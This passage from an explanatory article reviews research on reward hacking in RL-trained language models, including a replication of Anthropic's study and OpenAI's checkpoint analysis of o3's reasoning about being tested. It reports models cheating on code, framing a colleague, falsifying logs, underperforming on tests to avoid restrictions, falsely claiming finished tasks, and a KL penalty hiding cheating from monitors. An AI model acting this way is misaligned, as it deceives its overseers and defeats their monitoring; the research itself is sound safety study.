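Most of the misbehavior came from the scenario about framing a colleague. In the first run, the other five tests averaged only about 2.4%. The researchers also trained control models with the same RL but with the tricks disabled. The 32B model clearly misbehaved more than its control. The result for the 7B model is less certain because its control had also become slightly worse. Cheating on code seems to spread to other conduct in these models, but mostly in one scenario.

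In another version, Golechha and colleagues left out the documents and instead described the tricks in the prompt and told the models not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat under most settings of the KL penalty.

Olmo 32B tended to discuss the trick openly in its chain of thought when there was no penalty. A coefficient of 0.02 did not stop the cheating, but it had the unexpected effect of making the model write more often as though it were solving the problem properly. One possible reason is that the trick takes only a few tokens, so it adds little to the total divergence from the starting model, while a long passage about cheating adds much more. The models with no penalty misbehaved more on the other tests. A penalty that keeps the text near ordinary human writing may therefore limit the spread of misbehaviour but also hide the cheating from a monitor.

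Anthropic had also reported success with *inoculation prompting*, in which the model is told during RL that it may hack, so that hacking is no longer disobedient. In the replication by Golechha and colleagues, asking the model to hack led to the highest average rate of misbehavior, which seems to contradict Anthropic's result. But the rates were low and the error bars wide, and they agree that little can be concluded.

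### Bad conduct from documents alone

Even before any RL, training on the synthetic documents raised the average rate of misbehavior in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, though not in the two smaller models. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such effect. The documents in the replication described cheating without stressing any link to wider misconduct, so that link may have come from the larger models' earlier training.

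In another experiment with documents about reward hacking, Anthropic found that most of the change in a model's rate of hacking came within the first 59 million tokens. That is a tiny amount compared with a pre-training corpus, but the text was unusually concentrated on one subject. Anthropic lists the large volume of such text as a key limitation, and Golechha and colleagues mixed no ordinary text into their documents in the main runs. A few articles about cheating scattered through trillions of tokens might therefore have a much smaller effect.

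These results are evidence that the stages before RL affect how the finished model behaves. A developer who looked only at the finished Olmo 32B might blame RL for all of its misbehavior, even though the documents caused some of it. Developers might also use documents to teach good conduct early, but the replication did not test this.

### Tracing a behavior to a stage

Researchers usually trace where a behavior comes from by testing checkpoints saved during training. OpenAI did this after noticing that o3 sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test of its alignment, and that such remarks affected how it acted. Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined part of o3's RL on capabilities, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of responses with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this RL included no alignment tasks. In one scenario, the model reasoned more and more about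 oversight and scoring while its reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the wider increase in such thinking.

Widespread cheating did not cause this rise either, because the observed rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low. The model showed no misaligned persona and gave no bad answers on two of the tests from Anthropic's reward-hacking study.

Later training, which included safety training, changed the behavior in different directions. The table compares a late checkpoint from this RL with the released model:

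| Scenario | Reasoning about oversight or scoring | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid penalties | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming on a test to avoid restrictions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |

In the first row, safety training may have stopped the model from taking oversight into account, or only from writing about it. OpenAI does not yet know which happened. A checkpoint test that relies on the chain of thought can therefore miss a behavior that is still there.

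Even a perfect measurement would show only when a behavior grew. The tendency to reason about being tested may have come from pre-training text about AI evaluations, and RL may then have made it more frequent, as it did with "Okay" in Olmo. To separate these causes, a developer would have to run the same RL on base models trained on different text. Wang and colleagues did this for mid-training when they swapped "okay" for "chicken".

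Merging the training stages makes it harder to find the source of a behaviour. When developers train a new model on an RL-trained model's solutions, the new model can learn by imitation a habit that the first model learned from a reward. If demonstrations and rewards are also in the same batch, no checkpoint separates their effects, so the developer would have to train a second model without the suspected data to find the source.
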